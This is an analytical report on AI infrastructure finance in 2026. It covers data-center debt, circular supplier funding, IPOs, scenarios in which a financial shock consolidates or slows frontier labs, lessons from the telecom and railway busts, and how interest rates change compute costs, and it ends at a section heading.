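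For the same reasons, The Irish Times is misleading when it adds the $3 trillion to the $800 billion of debt and describes the sum as money invested. (Schroeder describes the $3 trillion as including debt, but Barr lists the two separately.) Adding the developers' loans as well would count some buildings twice, since the hyperscalers' rent repays those loans.

The ECB counts differently and found that eight companies, including Anthropic, had $4.5 trillion of such commitments, nearly four times its 2025 figure, according to Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt*. The speed of the increase supports the funding-limit view better than the size of either total, because discounting and cancellation rights would lower both totals.

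### Suppliers that fund their own customers

In circular finance, a supplier funds a customer, who spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab uses the money to buy its chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, and its share price may rise, which makes it easier to fund the next customer. If it stops investing, it loses the sales that had encouraged other investors, and the shortage of funding can look like a fall in demand.

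Barr estimates that hyperscalers and chip makers have put more than $100 billion of equity into labs and cloud startups. He describes this as a small share of the investors' balance sheets but critical for the recipients, which will eventually need to replace it with revenue from customers.

Guarantees like Broadcom's add to the danger. If AI demand fell, many borrowers could default while used chips were losing value, so a supplier might have to pay out on many guarantees just as its own sales dropped.

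The usual reply is that paying customers are arriving quickly. Google's cloud revenue rose 103% over the year to $30.7 billion in the September quarter, and Amazon's cloud unit took in $46 billion, according to NDTV Profit. At that rate, the two together would take in about $307 billion a year. Supplier investments of $100 billion, spread over several years and partly spent on chips, can't account for most of that revenue.

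But labs also pay for cloud services with money from other investors, who could stop funding them too. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet had $1.45 trillion of unfilled cloud orders in the first quarter of 2026, according to Barchart's *How 5 Giant Stocks Are Causing a Potentially Nuclear Debt Headache*. Such orders are weaker evidence of demand than revenue, because a lab may need to raise more money before it can pay for them. The best test would be how much of their computing bills the labs cover with payments from their own customers.

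### Selling shares instead of borrowing

Companies that reach the limits of the debt market can still sell shares, which creates no debt and brings in a much wider group of investors, including ordinary savers. ECB staff estimate that companies going public in the United States will raise about $212 billion in 2026, up from about $44 billion in 2025, according to Realtid. SpaceX went public in June, and Anthropic followed in November. The estimate covers every industry, but it exceeds the $170 billion in outside funding that the four hyperscalers would need in 2027 at 40% growth.

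Share sales are least reliable when debt is also hard to get. The ECB notes that waves of new listings have often coincided with stock market peaks, and Bloomberg reports that three smaller AI infrastructure companies had already had trouble with their listings or plans to list. When share prices fall, existing owners must also give up more of the company to raise the same amount. A lab worth $1 trillion can raise $50 billion by giving new shareholders about 5% of the company. If its value fell to $250 billion, it would have to give them about 17%.

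## The view that a shock would concentrate AI development, not slow it

A fall in share prices would hurt some labs much more than others. On this view, stronger companies would take over failed labs' chips, sites and staff at a discount, and the largest training runs would continue.

Sergey Toporov, a partner at the venture capital firm Leta Capital, expects the survivors of a crash to be the companies "that own distribution," meaning those that already reach many customers. On that view, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would probably survive while smaller developers merged or specialized, according to Fast Company South Africa.

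Opinion on neoclouds has also shifted toward expecting consolidation. In June, the research firm Gartner (2026) described them as challenging the hyperscalers' dominance. By October, its analysts expected 80% of neoclouds to close or become part of another company by 2030, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Turmoil hits AI buildout as neoclouds face pressure*, a repost of a CNBC story. Some investors seem to expect the same among labs. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, attributes an 11% one-day rise in Anthropic's shares in November to a belief that it would inherit OpenAI's customers.

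Others think the survivors would cut back too. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) agrees that neoclouds would go out of business but expects hyperscalers to halt data center construction and pause research spending. S&P Global (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which companies cut innovation spending, reducing long-term investment and the economy's potential growth.

A reader argued to the AI writer Benjamin Todd that a crash could slow AI progress, because progress depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field, and a crash would probably disrupt both. Todd replied that past investment had locked in a lot of compute growth, that cuts might take a couple of years to have an effect, and that new advances might attract more money in the meantime. This persuaded the reader that a self-reinforcing slump was less likely. Todd also pointed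 out that hyperscalers' revenue tends to hold up in downturns, though he found this less reassuring now that debt funds much more of their spending.

Todd's reply explains why a slowdown might come late, but consolidation also requires the survivors to keep spending. In *Bubbles Productive and Unproductive*, the economist Brad DeLong describes the dominant technology platforms as investing to protect the positions they already hold. A company that fears losing its search or software business to a rival's AI has a reason to keep building even if the new data centers earn poor returns.

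### How a smaller total can support a larger training run

Suppose five labs each hold 20 units of computing power, or 100 in total. A shock removes 40% of the total and leaves two labs with 30 units each. If each lab still devotes the same share of its computing power to its biggest training run, the largest run grows by half even though the industry's total computing power has fallen.

If the labs start out equal in size, the largest run grows whenever the share of compute that remains is larger than the share of labs that survive. In the example, 60% of the compute remains and 40% of the labs survive, so the largest run grows. The two survivors would have less compute than they started with only if the shock removed more than 60% of the total. If four labs survived instead of two, each would have 15 units, and the largest run would shrink by a quarter.

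Real labs have more room to expand than the example allows, because they can also take computing power from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Computing power can move between labs without a crash. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center and all of Colossus 1, which is equivalent to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

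But a lab gets this gain only once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and at that rate a lab's computing power grows by half in three and a half months. Even if a single lab ended up with all 60 remaining units, three times its original 20, the gain would equal about nine and a half months of growth. Consolidation could therefore make up for a short pause in construction, but not for one that lasted several years.

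The example also leaves out the failed labs' customers. Suppose each lab used 10 of its 20 units to serve users and 10 for research and training. If all the users moved to the two survivors and kept using AI as much as before, they would need 50 of the remaining 60 units. Each survivor would have 5 units left for research and training, half as much as before the shock. The largest run would grow by half only if use also fell by 40%, or if the survivors turned customers away. They could do that by raising prices, which would also bring in money for new chips.

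The remaining chips may not work well together either. Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors need different software, and a lab can't easily combine machines in distant buildings for one training run. A surviving lab could still use a distant site to serve customers and move its training to better-connected machines.

### The telecom and railway busts

The telecom bust after 2000 seems to support the consolidation view. Carriers had borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, and those in the US roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002. Ramzanali reports that 4,800 of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies founded during the boom had disappeared by mid-2003. But US internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year through 2002, according to an estimate by Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician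 who studies financial manias.

Traffic could keep growing because carriers had laid far more fiber than they needed. Only 2.7% of the fiber from the boom carried a signal in 2002, according to CoinGeek's *The AI data center boom*, an opinion column and a weak source for the exact figure. Wholesale prices on some busy routes fell by around 90% within a few years. New owners could meet rising demand by connecting fiber that was already in the ground. Verizon, for example, acquired the WorldCom network by buying WorldCom's successor, MCI.

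AI companies have no comparable reserve of idle chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI processors had risen by about 30% that year because supply was tight. Waters reports that SpaceX cut its rental price for Nvidia's newest chips by up to 35% in November, so some slack may have appeared since then, but far less than the excess of fiber. Growth in use is also not the same as frontier progress. Internet traffic could grow on old cable, while a much larger training run usually needs more chips or better ones. The telecom bust is therefore good evidence that people would keep using AI after a crash, but weaker evidence that labs would keep training larger models.

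*A trillion-dollar game of corporate chicken* notes that Reuters columnist Edward Chancellor has drawn lessons for AI from Britain's railway boom of the 1840s. Parliament authorized roughly 9,500 miles of new line during the boom. Railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost more than half their value by 1850, but construction spending kept rising after the shares began to fall, and reached about 7% of national income in 1847. The network grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to more than 6,000 in 1850, and passenger numbers roughly doubled.

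Construction continued partly because investors had bought shares with a small deposit and were legally bound to pay the rest in installments, many of them long after the shares had stopped looking attractive. Anthropic's chip lenders made a similar commitment when they agreed to release money in stages. But by 1850 annual spending on British railways had fallen by more than half from its peak, and companies never built about a third of the authorized lines. Larger companies bought or leased weaker ones, so consolidation and slower construction happened together.

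The technology analyst Parekh (2026), in *AI*, draws a similar lesson from earlier booms and expects the AI buildout to go ahead, "just slower." He puts peak investment at 2.2% of GDP for American railroads, 1.1% for telecom and the internet, and 3.6% for AI. If AI investment is more than three times telecom's as a share of GDP, the surviving companies would need to be correspondingly richer to sustain it.

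### Fiber lasts longer than chips

*Thinking through an AI bubble* points out that the fiber and railroad track new owners got after the two busts stayed useful for decades. In a data center, only the building and the power connection last that long, and they account for a little under a third of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's example campus.

Companies have disagreed about how long this equipment lasts. *AI Capex Arms Race* (Dubach, 2026) reports that hyperscalers lengthened the assumed life of their servers from four years to five and then six, which lowered the yearly cost in their accounts. Amazon later shortened its estimate. A chip can also become a poor buy while it still works. Epoch AI says AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a chip bought five years ago delivers about 27% as much computing per dollar of its original price as a new one.

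Rents in 2026 suggest that old chips can stay valuable for longer than this implies. Contrary Research found that rents for Nvidia's H100, a four-year-old design, had started to rise even though much newer chips were available. But rising rents during a shortage don't show what the same chips would be worth in a crash, when buyers would have more choice. In Marketplace's *Tech stocks fall over concerns about data center debt*, Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, wonders what the equipment and buildings will be worth when tenants' leases end in perhaps five years.

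A surviving lab would therefore benefit most if it took over chips quickly. If bankruptcy courts took two years to settle who owned them, the lab might prefer to buy new ones. A site with a grid connection would still be valuable after that delay.

### Who could afford to buy

The consolidation view assumes that somebody who can use the assets well can also pay for them. *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992), a theoretical paper on fire sales by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, explains why this assumption can fail. The best buyer for specialized equipment is usually another company in the same industry. But a shock to the industry hits that company too, so it may be unable to borrow when its rival has to sell. The equipment then goes cheaply to an outsider who can't use it as well.

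Suppose a failed company's cluster would be worth $10 billion to a frontier lab but only $4 billion to an investor who would rent it out for ordinary business computing. If no lab can raise more than $3 billion, the investor can outbid them all. Total installed compute doesn't fall, but the frontier labs get none of the chips unless they can rent them back. Shleifer and Vishny also concluded that lenders who expect low resale prices will lend less. Doubts about who would buy used chips could therefore reduce funding before anyone defaults.

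The likely buyers do depend on the same boom. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* notes that six of the eight most valuable American technology companies develop large language models or supply companies that do, and the other two are adding such models to their products. But even the hyperscalers with negative free cash flow could borrow in 2026, so the problem is more serious for the labs and neoclouds.

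Labs can also take over computing power without buying it. Cloud companies own most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If either lab failed, the owners could rent suitable chips to another lab within weeks. Fire sales are therefore a greater risk for chips owned by neoclouds and special purpose vehicles, but even then a guarantor may take over the lease, as Broadcom can in the Anthropic deal.

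However, cloud providers might struggle to replace a failed lab with another customer of the same size. *The AI Demand Bubble*, an article highly critical of the industry from the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, cites a Barclays estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic account for 73% of Amazon's AI revenue in 2026. If one of them failed, the other would be the obvious customer for the freed capacity and could demand a low price. That would help the surviving lab train its next model, but give Amazon less reason to build capacity for the model after that.

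Ramzanali proposes that Congress turn stranded data centers into a public cloud and fund AI research that companies abandon. Under that plan, some of the computing power would go to public projects instead of to the surviving labs.

### What concentration costs

Having fewer labs could slow progress even if each had more computing power, because they would try fewer different ideas. Suppose each lab has one main research project, with a 10% chance each year of producing an important advance. If the projects are independent, five labs have a 41% chance of producing at least one advance in a year, while two labs have a 19% chance. If the two remaining labs used their extra computing power to pursue three projects between them, the chance would rise to 27%.

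These figures probably overstate the loss, because labs often pursue similar ideas and hire researchers from one another. Five labs that train nearly identical models also use a lot of computing to repeat each other's work. A merged lab could use that computing for experiments instead, if its managers were willing to support several approaches at once.

The loss of competition may matter more. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026) argues that rivalry has accelerated innovation but also concentrated frontier development in the few organizations that can pay for it. A lab with only one serious rival has less reason to release a better model quickly or keep its prices low. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* adds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google already have better access to data, customers and talent than other cloud companies, so a new lab would have trouble replacing one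 that had failed.

### Telling consolidation from slowing

Three measures can help separate the two outcomes after a shock.

| Measure | Consolidation without slowing | Slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Total installed compute | Grows more slowly or shrinks | Grows more slowly or shrinks |
| Largest training run | Keeps growing at the earlier rate | Grows more slowly or shrinks |
| Interval between frontier releases | Stays about the same | Lengthens |

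Total installed compute can show whether a shock has affected construction, but not whether it has concentrated AI development or slowed it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks sites through satellite images and permits, and by September 2026 it covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Measuring a shock's effect on ownership requires a baseline from before the shock, because ownership was already becoming more concentrated. The five largest hyperscalers owned 63% of AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

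The size of the largest training run is a more direct test. In the example, the rise from 20 to 30 units would be a slowdown if the labs had been doubling their runs every year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six, so growth well below fourfold for more than a year would suggest slowing. But labs rarely disclose these figures, and the largest run in Epoch AI's estimate is still the one for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* separates the growth of training runs from the growth of a lab's total stock of computing power, which implies that a lab can also enlarge its next run by moving computing power away from customers or smaller experiments. The largest run could therefore keep growing for a while after the supply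 of new chips had slowed.

Release dates are public, so the pace of frontier AI can be measured by the time between models that clearly improve on the previous best across a fixed set of tests. This is better than counting every new model, because if three of five labs closed, the industry would release fewer models even if the other two kept to their schedules. The time between improvements could still lengthen for reasons other than a credit shock, such as a safety review or a failed training run.

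All three measures would respond late. If Todd is right that cuts take a couple of years to have an effect, a shock in late 2026 might not reduce the supply of new computing power much until late 2028. Regular releases in 2027 would fit the consolidation view, but they would also be likely if a slowdown were still coming.

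## How much a higher interest rate adds to the cost of compute

Whether higher interest rates slow AI depends partly on how much they add to the cost of compute. Labs would hardly notice a 2% increase, but a 50% increase would make many projects unprofitable. The actual increase is somewhere in between, and it is much larger for buildings than for chips.

### The yearly capital charge

A company that buys chips has to earn back the purchase price while they are still useful, plus a return for whoever put up the money. The capital charge is the equal yearly payment that covers both:

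yearly charge = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the number of years over which the company repays the money. A payment P due k years from now is worth P / (1 + r)^k today, so n payments of P, one at the end of each year, are together worth P × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r. The yearly charge is the P that makes this total equal to the cost.

For a $100 machine that lasts two years, the annual charge at a 10% interest rate is $57.62. In the first year, $10 of that is interest and $47.62 reduces the debt to $52.38. In the second year, $5.24 is interest and the remaining $52.38 pays off the debt.

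### A $50 billion campus

Take a campus that costs $50 billion and supplies 1 gigawatt to its computers. Chips and other computing equipment cost $35 billion, and buildings and power equipment cost $15 billion.

Published estimates put the cost per gigawatt toward the upper end of the range. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives the broker Bernstein's figure of $35 billion and Nvidia's range of $50–60 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates $44 billion, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. The total is closer to $30 billion if the gigawatt also has to run the cooling and other systems. The manufacturer Foxconn expects up to $47 billion for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The Information reports that Nvidia's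 Jensen Huang has said a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion.

The example repays the chips over five years, the length of Anthropic's chip lease. Five years is also midway between the six years over which CoreWeave depreciates its chips and the four years Nebius uses, according to Wing VC's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026). The example repays the buildings over 20 years, the combined length of Meta's leases on Hyperion, which run for five consecutive four-year terms from 2029 until the project's bond matures in 2049, according to Van Nieuwerburgh.

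| | Cost | Years | Yearly charge at 6% | Yearly charge at 10% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and equipment | $35 billion | 5 | $8.3 billion | $9.2 billion | 11% |
| Buildings and power | $15 billion | 20 | $1.3 billion | $1.8 billion | 35% |
| Total | $50 billion | | $9.6 billion | $11.0 billion | 14% |

The chip charge rises by only 11% because most of it repays the chips' purchase price. Chips lose value quickly, so the owner pays for them over five years, which leaves little time for interest to build up. At a 6% interest rate, interest makes up about 16% of the total paid for the chips, compared with 43% for the buildings, which are paid for over twenty years.

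The cost split affects the result only slightly. Bernstein attributes about 58% of the cost to computing hardware, compared with 70% in the example, and with that split the higher interest rate raises the total charge by 16%. Epoch AI uses the same formula in its model of a typical 1-gigawatt site, with a yearly charge of 24% of cost for servers and 13% for the facility. At a 6% interest rate, the example's charges are almost 24% and about 9%, so buildings count for more in Epoch AI's model.

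A four-point rise in interest rates may raise the cost of capital by less than four points. If lenders provide 40% of the money and shareholders' required return stays the same, the cost of capital rises from 6% to 7.6%, and the campus's yearly charge rises by about 6%. But shareholders often want a higher return when bonds pay more, so the yearly charge is more likely to rise by between 6% and 14%.

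The formula leaves out interest during construction. If the owner spends the $15 billion for buildings evenly over two years, it pays roughly $0.9 billion in interest before the campus opens at a rate of 6%, or $1.5 billion at 10%. If the finished campus has to wait a year for its grid connection, the owner also pays $3 billion in interest at 6%, or $5 billion at 10%, while the chips age.

### How much a project can borrow

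Lenders decide how much to lend by comparing a project's expected cash flow with its debt service, the yearly payments of interest and principal. For chip loans with a guarantee from Nvidia, banks want cash flow of at least 1.3 times debt service, which usually allows a loan of 70 to 80% of the equipment's value. These figures come from *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), a report by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells advice to such lenders.

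If contracts guarantee the campus $9.4 billion a year after running costs, a lender that applies the 1.3 ratio will allow $7.2 billion of annual debt service. That supports loans for 75% of the cost at 6% interest, but smaller loans at 10%.

| Billions of dollars | At 6% | At 10% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan for chips | 26.25 | 23.62 | −10% |
| Loan for buildings | 11.25 | 8.35 | −26% |
| Owner's own money | 12.50 | 18.03 | +44% |

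The owner has to find another $5.5 billion before the campus opens. A hyperscaler can take that from its operating cash, but the limit on borrowing may force a small developer to give up the project, even if it would be profitable at the higher rate, which raises yearly cost by 14%.

A guarantor can affect a borrower's rate more than the Federal Reserve can. If the borrower lost a backstop like Broadcom's and had to pay 8.5% instead of 5.75%, the yearly charge for the campus's chips would rise by at most about 8%, or $630 million.

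According to Wing VC, CoreWeave has borrowed at 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate for a project with a hyperscaler as the customer, and at 5.5 points over it for one with weaker customers and shorter contracts. The 3.25-point gap equals thirteen quarter-point rate changes by the Federal Reserve.

Nvidia's guarantee program suggests that neoclouds value a guarantee for more than the lower interest rate. Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's chips at a minimum price for about six years and takes a share of any rent above that minimum. In an illustration by Nishball and colleagues, customers pay $6.75 an hour per chip in the first year, and Nvidia's minimum is $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23. Over six years it collects about 18% of the revenue, much more than the neocloud would save in interest. A neocloud would accept those terms only if it couldn't get the loan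 otherwise, which would be credit rationing rather than a high price for credit.

### How a 14% rise in cost can erase most of the profit

Arkady Volozh, the chief executive of Nebius, said people underestimate the difference between borrowing at 6% and at 9 or 10%. "On a 5-year contract, it's like 20% of extra margins," he said in an interview quoted in Duprey's *What Nebius CEO Just Said Shows How Quickly the Fed Can Kill the AI Boom*. Duprey takes this to mean that the higher rate would erase roughly 20% of Nebius's margins.

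Volozh seems to have multiplied four percentage points by five years. The result, 20%, is the extra interest as a share of the loan if the borrower repays nothing until the end. If it repays in equal installments, the extra interest is about 13% of the loan. Neither figure is a share of revenue or profit, which is what "margin" usually means.

Nishball and colleagues calculate that raising a neocloud's funding cost from 5.62% to 10% would cut its pre-tax profit by almost two-thirds, from 14.8% of revenue to 5.4%.

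The result is similar for the campus, assuming it earns $13 billion a year in rent and costs $1.5 billion a year to run. Foxconn estimates the electricity bill alone at $1.3 billion, while Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and use imply about $0.6 billion. At a 6% cost of capital, $1.9 billion is left after running costs and the capital charge, or 14% of revenue. At 10%, only $0.5 billion is left. The higher rate adds $1.4 billion a year to costs, which is modest relative to the rent but removes nearly three-quarters of the profit.

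Volozh also said that Nebius could borrow at 10 to 12% but that its business wouldn't work at those rates. For Nebius, then, the obstacle was the interest rate rather than access to credit. He was seeking tens of billions of dollars in cheaper financing, so he had a reason to stress the problem.

Nebius has found cheaper ways to raise money. In March 2026 it sold $4.3 billion of notes at interest rates of 1.25% and 2.625%, which investors accepted because they can exchange the notes for shares. In July it borrowed $775 million at 2.5 percentage points over the benchmark, or a little over 6%. Its customers also paid $3.2 billion in advance during the first quarter, more than its $2.5 billion of capital spending. These advances are in effect loans, which customers will make only while computing power is scarce.

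*Impact of rising financing costs on the AI CapEx cycle*, published by the investment firm State Street in August 2026, also finds the main financial strain among neoclouds and labs, while the hyperscalers' main problem is uncertainty about what their spending will earn. It doesn't estimate how much a given rate rise adds to costs. In July, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost more than 7% of the insured amount a year, compared with about 2% for Oracle and 0.5 to 0.85% for the largest technology companies. State Street cautions that some CoreWeave shareholders may have bought this insurance to protect their shares, which would push its price above what the default risk justifies.

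State Street also warns that companies are issuing bonds for ten or twenty years while chips can be obsolete in three to five. In the example, a ten-year loan for the chips at 6% would cut the yearly payment from $8.3 billion to $4.8 billion, but the owner would still owe about $20 billion after five years, when the chips might need replacing. Payments on the longer loan also depend more on the interest rate at the time of borrowing, and would be 20% higher at 10% than at 6%.

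### Rent, idle time and chip life

A fairly small mistake about the chips could cost an owner as much as getting the interest rate wrong by four points. The table starts from the same $1.9 billion of yearly profit and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Effect on yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Cost of capital rises from 6% to 10% | −$1.4 billion |
| Rent per chip falls 10% | −$1.3 billion |
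| Customers rent 80% of available hours instead of 90% | −$1.4 billion |
| Chips last four years instead of five | −$1.8 billion |
| Chips last three years instead of five | −$4.8 billion |
| Chips last six years instead of five | +$1.2 billion |

Rents have moved by far more than 10%. The hourly rent for an Nvidia H100 fell from about $8 in early 2024 to $1.70 by October 2025, then rose to about $2.35 by March 2026, according to Wing VC. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* reports that rents on one-year contracts rose roughly 36% between May 2025 and May 2026. A rise of that size would add about $4.7 billion to the campus's yearly income, over three times the extra capital charge at 10%. An owner with a five-year contract at a fixed price would miss that gain but would be protected if rents fell, as long as the customer kept paying.

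SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that in early 2026, capacity available without a long contract had sold out across all types of AI processor. Idle chips weren't a problem then, but they would become one if demand weakened.

Chip life is probably the largest unknown. Epoch AI estimates that a typical site costs about $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, staff and taxes. The estimate rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Prices for used chips could help settle the question, but Wing VC found only $26.3 million of documented sales in the broadest three-year dataset. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of the value of data centers that SB Energy is building for OpenAI, but this covers buildings and power equipment and excludes Nvidia's own chips.

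These risks can also occur together, and an owner that could survive any one of them might not survive all three. A fall in demand for AI would lower rents, leave chips idle, and make lenders charge more because borrowers would be more likely to default.

### Why shares in labs are more sensitive

A lab's investors wait much longer for their money than its chip lenders do. A payoff of $100 billion in ten years is worth $38.6 billion today to an investor who requires a 10% annual return. If the investor requires 12%, it is worth $32.2 billion, about 16% less. The same two-percentage-point rise would add only 7% to the campus's yearly charge.

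The loss is greater if the lab's profits arrive over many years after that. For example, a lab might pay shareholders nothing for ten years, then $10 billion in the eleventh year and 4% more each year after that. Its shares would be worth about $64 billion if investors require a 10% return and $40 billion if they require 12%, a fall of 37%.

The standard way to value a fast-growing company can hide this sensitivity. Mint's *Why Anthropic need not fret if its IPO value is closer to $1 trillion than $2 trillion* (2026) multiplies Anthropic's forecast revenue for 2029, nearly $270 billion, by 7.5 to reach a value of about $2 trillion two years from now. Discounting at 15% a year gives $1.5 trillion today. Using 17% instead would lower that by only 3%. But the 7.5 is a guess about what investors will pay in two years, and they will pay less if the returns they require have risen. At 5.4 times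 revenue, the bottom of the range that Mint gives for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, Anthropic would be worth about $1.1 trillion today.

Investors may not value AI labs on their future cash flows at all. In *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) recalls his earlier argument that buyers would instead price Anthropic and OpenAI on measures such as annualized revenue. Higher rates would then affect a lab's share price mainly by lowering the prices of the companies that buyers compare it with.

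Anthropic's listing shows that fast growth can outweigh worse market conditions. In August, its backers had reportedly hoped for a $2 trillion valuation, before rising interest rates and a possible change in American data center policy hurt technology shares. In November it sold shares above its planned price range, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That was about 50% higher than its valuation in May. Its quarterly revenue had just risen 47%, so the listing is weak evidence of how a slower-growing lab would fare.

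Anthropic raised $107.3 billion, including a private sale of shares, which is enough to buy two of the example campuses outright. If the shares had sold for 16% less, it would have raised about $17 billion less, or a third of the price of a campus.

### What higher rates can stop

Higher rates are least likely to stop a campus that is already running. Its owner can't recover the $50 billion by shutting it down, so the owner will keep renting out the chips as long as the rent exceeds the running costs, even if the owner can't fully repay its lenders. Owners who borrowed at a fixed rate also won't pay more interest until they need a new loan.

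The strongest companies can absorb a moderate rise on new projects too. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the $27 billion of debt for Hyperion carries 6.58% interest, at least a percentage point more than Meta would have paid to borrow directly. Meta accepted more than $5 billion of extra interest over the life of the bond to keep the debt off its balance sheet. A one-point rise in the Federal Reserve's rate is therefore unlikely to make such a company cancel a data center. AI spending also kept growing when rates rose after 2022.

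A lab can also absorb some of the increase. If the campus's owner passed on the full cost of a rise in the interest rate from 6% to 10%, the total cost of computing power, including running costs, would increase by about 12%. Epoch AI estimates that chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, and at that rate about five months of hardware improvement would offset the increase. Until then, a lab on a fixed budget would have to rent less computing power, but a lab that expected large profits from its next model would have little reason to cancel that model.

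Buildings that have no tenant, or whose financing is incomplete, are much easier to stop. A developer that has agreed on a fixed rent but hasn't yet fixed its interest rate bears the whole 35% increase. If it can still renegotiate the rent, a tenant that badly needs the space might pay the extra $0.45 billion a year, which is only about 3.5% of the campus's $13 billion rent. Without such a tenant, lenders will offer less, and the developer may never start. If it doesn't, the chips that would have gone into the building a year or two later will need another site.

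Small neoclouds are at risk even if interest rates don't rise further. In 2026, according to Wing VC, lenders were still quoting those without a financially strong customer 8 to 9 percentage points over the benchmark, or roughly 12% in total. Volozh said that Nebius, a much larger company, couldn't make money at that rate. Some small neoclouds may be able to by charging high rents on short contracts, but they would have little protection if rents fell.

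## AI spending while interest rates rose, 2022 to 2025

If a four-point rise in interest rates adds only about 14% to the yearly cost of a campus, companies that expect strong demand should keep building when rates rise. We can test this against 2022 and 2023, when the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate by more than five percentage points. Capital spending at the four largest hyperscalers fell slightly in 2023, then grew by more than half in each of the next two years.

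The rise in interest rates was what economists call a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one possible cause and they look for the effect. The Federal Reserve raised rates to bring down inflation, so AI companies' plans did not cause the increases. But OpenAI released ChatGPT while rates were still rising, and demand for AI chips jumped. Because these two large changes came so close together, it is hard to tell how each affected AI spending.

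### Interest rates and capex by year

The Federal Reserve raised its rate eleven times between March 2022 and July 2023, held it at 5.25–5.50% until September 2024, and then cut it six times by December 2025, according to its *Open Market Operations*. The ten-year yields in the table are yearly averages from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). Capex is in billions of dollars.

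| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rate at year end | 0–0.25% | 4.25–4.50% | 5.25–5.50% | 4.25–4.50% | 3.50–3.75% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 1.45% | 2.95% | 3.96% | 4.21% | 4.29% |
| Amazon | 55 | 58 | 48 | 78 | 128 |
| Alphabet | 25 | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 |
| Meta | 19 | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 23 | 25 | 35 | 56 | 83 |
| Four companies | 122 | 146 | 143 | 226 | 374 |

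Alphabet (2026) reported its figures for 2023 to 2025, and Meta (2026) reported its figures for 2024 and 2025. Amazon's last two figures are its reported operating cash flow minus its reported free cash flow, and its 2023 figure comes from Weiss Ratings. The other capex figures are approximate. Microsoft's figures exclude equipment acquired through finance leases, which its headline capex includes.

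DoubleLine's *AI Capex Is Still Booming as Momentum Slows* supports the overall pattern with a separate count, which puts the combined capex of these four companies and Oracle at $154 billion in 2023, $239 billion in 2024 and $412 billion in 2025. Oracle's spending accounts for most of the difference between those totals and the table.

The companies' spending rose 58% in 2024, even though the policy rate was at its peak for most of the year, so they didn't wait for cheaper money. Later cuts brought the policy rate down 1.75 points from its peak but didn't make long-term borrowing cheaper. The ten-year yield averaged higher in 2025 than in 2023.

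### What did shrink

Amazon reported free cash flow, adjusted for equipment leases, of minus $12.8 billion in 2022. In 2023 it cut its purchases of property and equipment by 17%, before deducting proceeds from selling old equipment, and its adjusted free cash flow recovered to $35.5 billion. Most of the cut was to warehouses and delivery, which Amazon had expanded too quickly during the pandemic. The other three companies together spent about 8% more in 2023 than in 2022.

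Meta also cut back, although it had plenty of cash. Its shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022 as advertising slowed and investors objected to its spending on virtual reality. It then cut more than 20,000 jobs in two rounds and reduced capex from about $32 billion to $28 billion. Part of the capex reduction came from redesigning its data centers for AI, so it wasn't purely a response to financial pressure.

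Venture funding, the money that investment funds put into young companies, fell by more than half worldwide between 2021 and 2023, but the leading AI labs largely escaped the decline. A smaller venture market can still leave more money for frontier labs. Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, when the policy rate was already above 4%. By mid-2026 AI had come to dominate venture capital, with $220 billion going to AI companies so far that year and $33 billion to all others (Slok, 2026, *AI and Financial Stability*).

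Office construction fell soon after rates began to rise, while data center construction kept growing. The fall in office construction looks more like the textbook effect of higher rates than the other declines do, but remote work had also left many offices half empty.

### Slok's explanation

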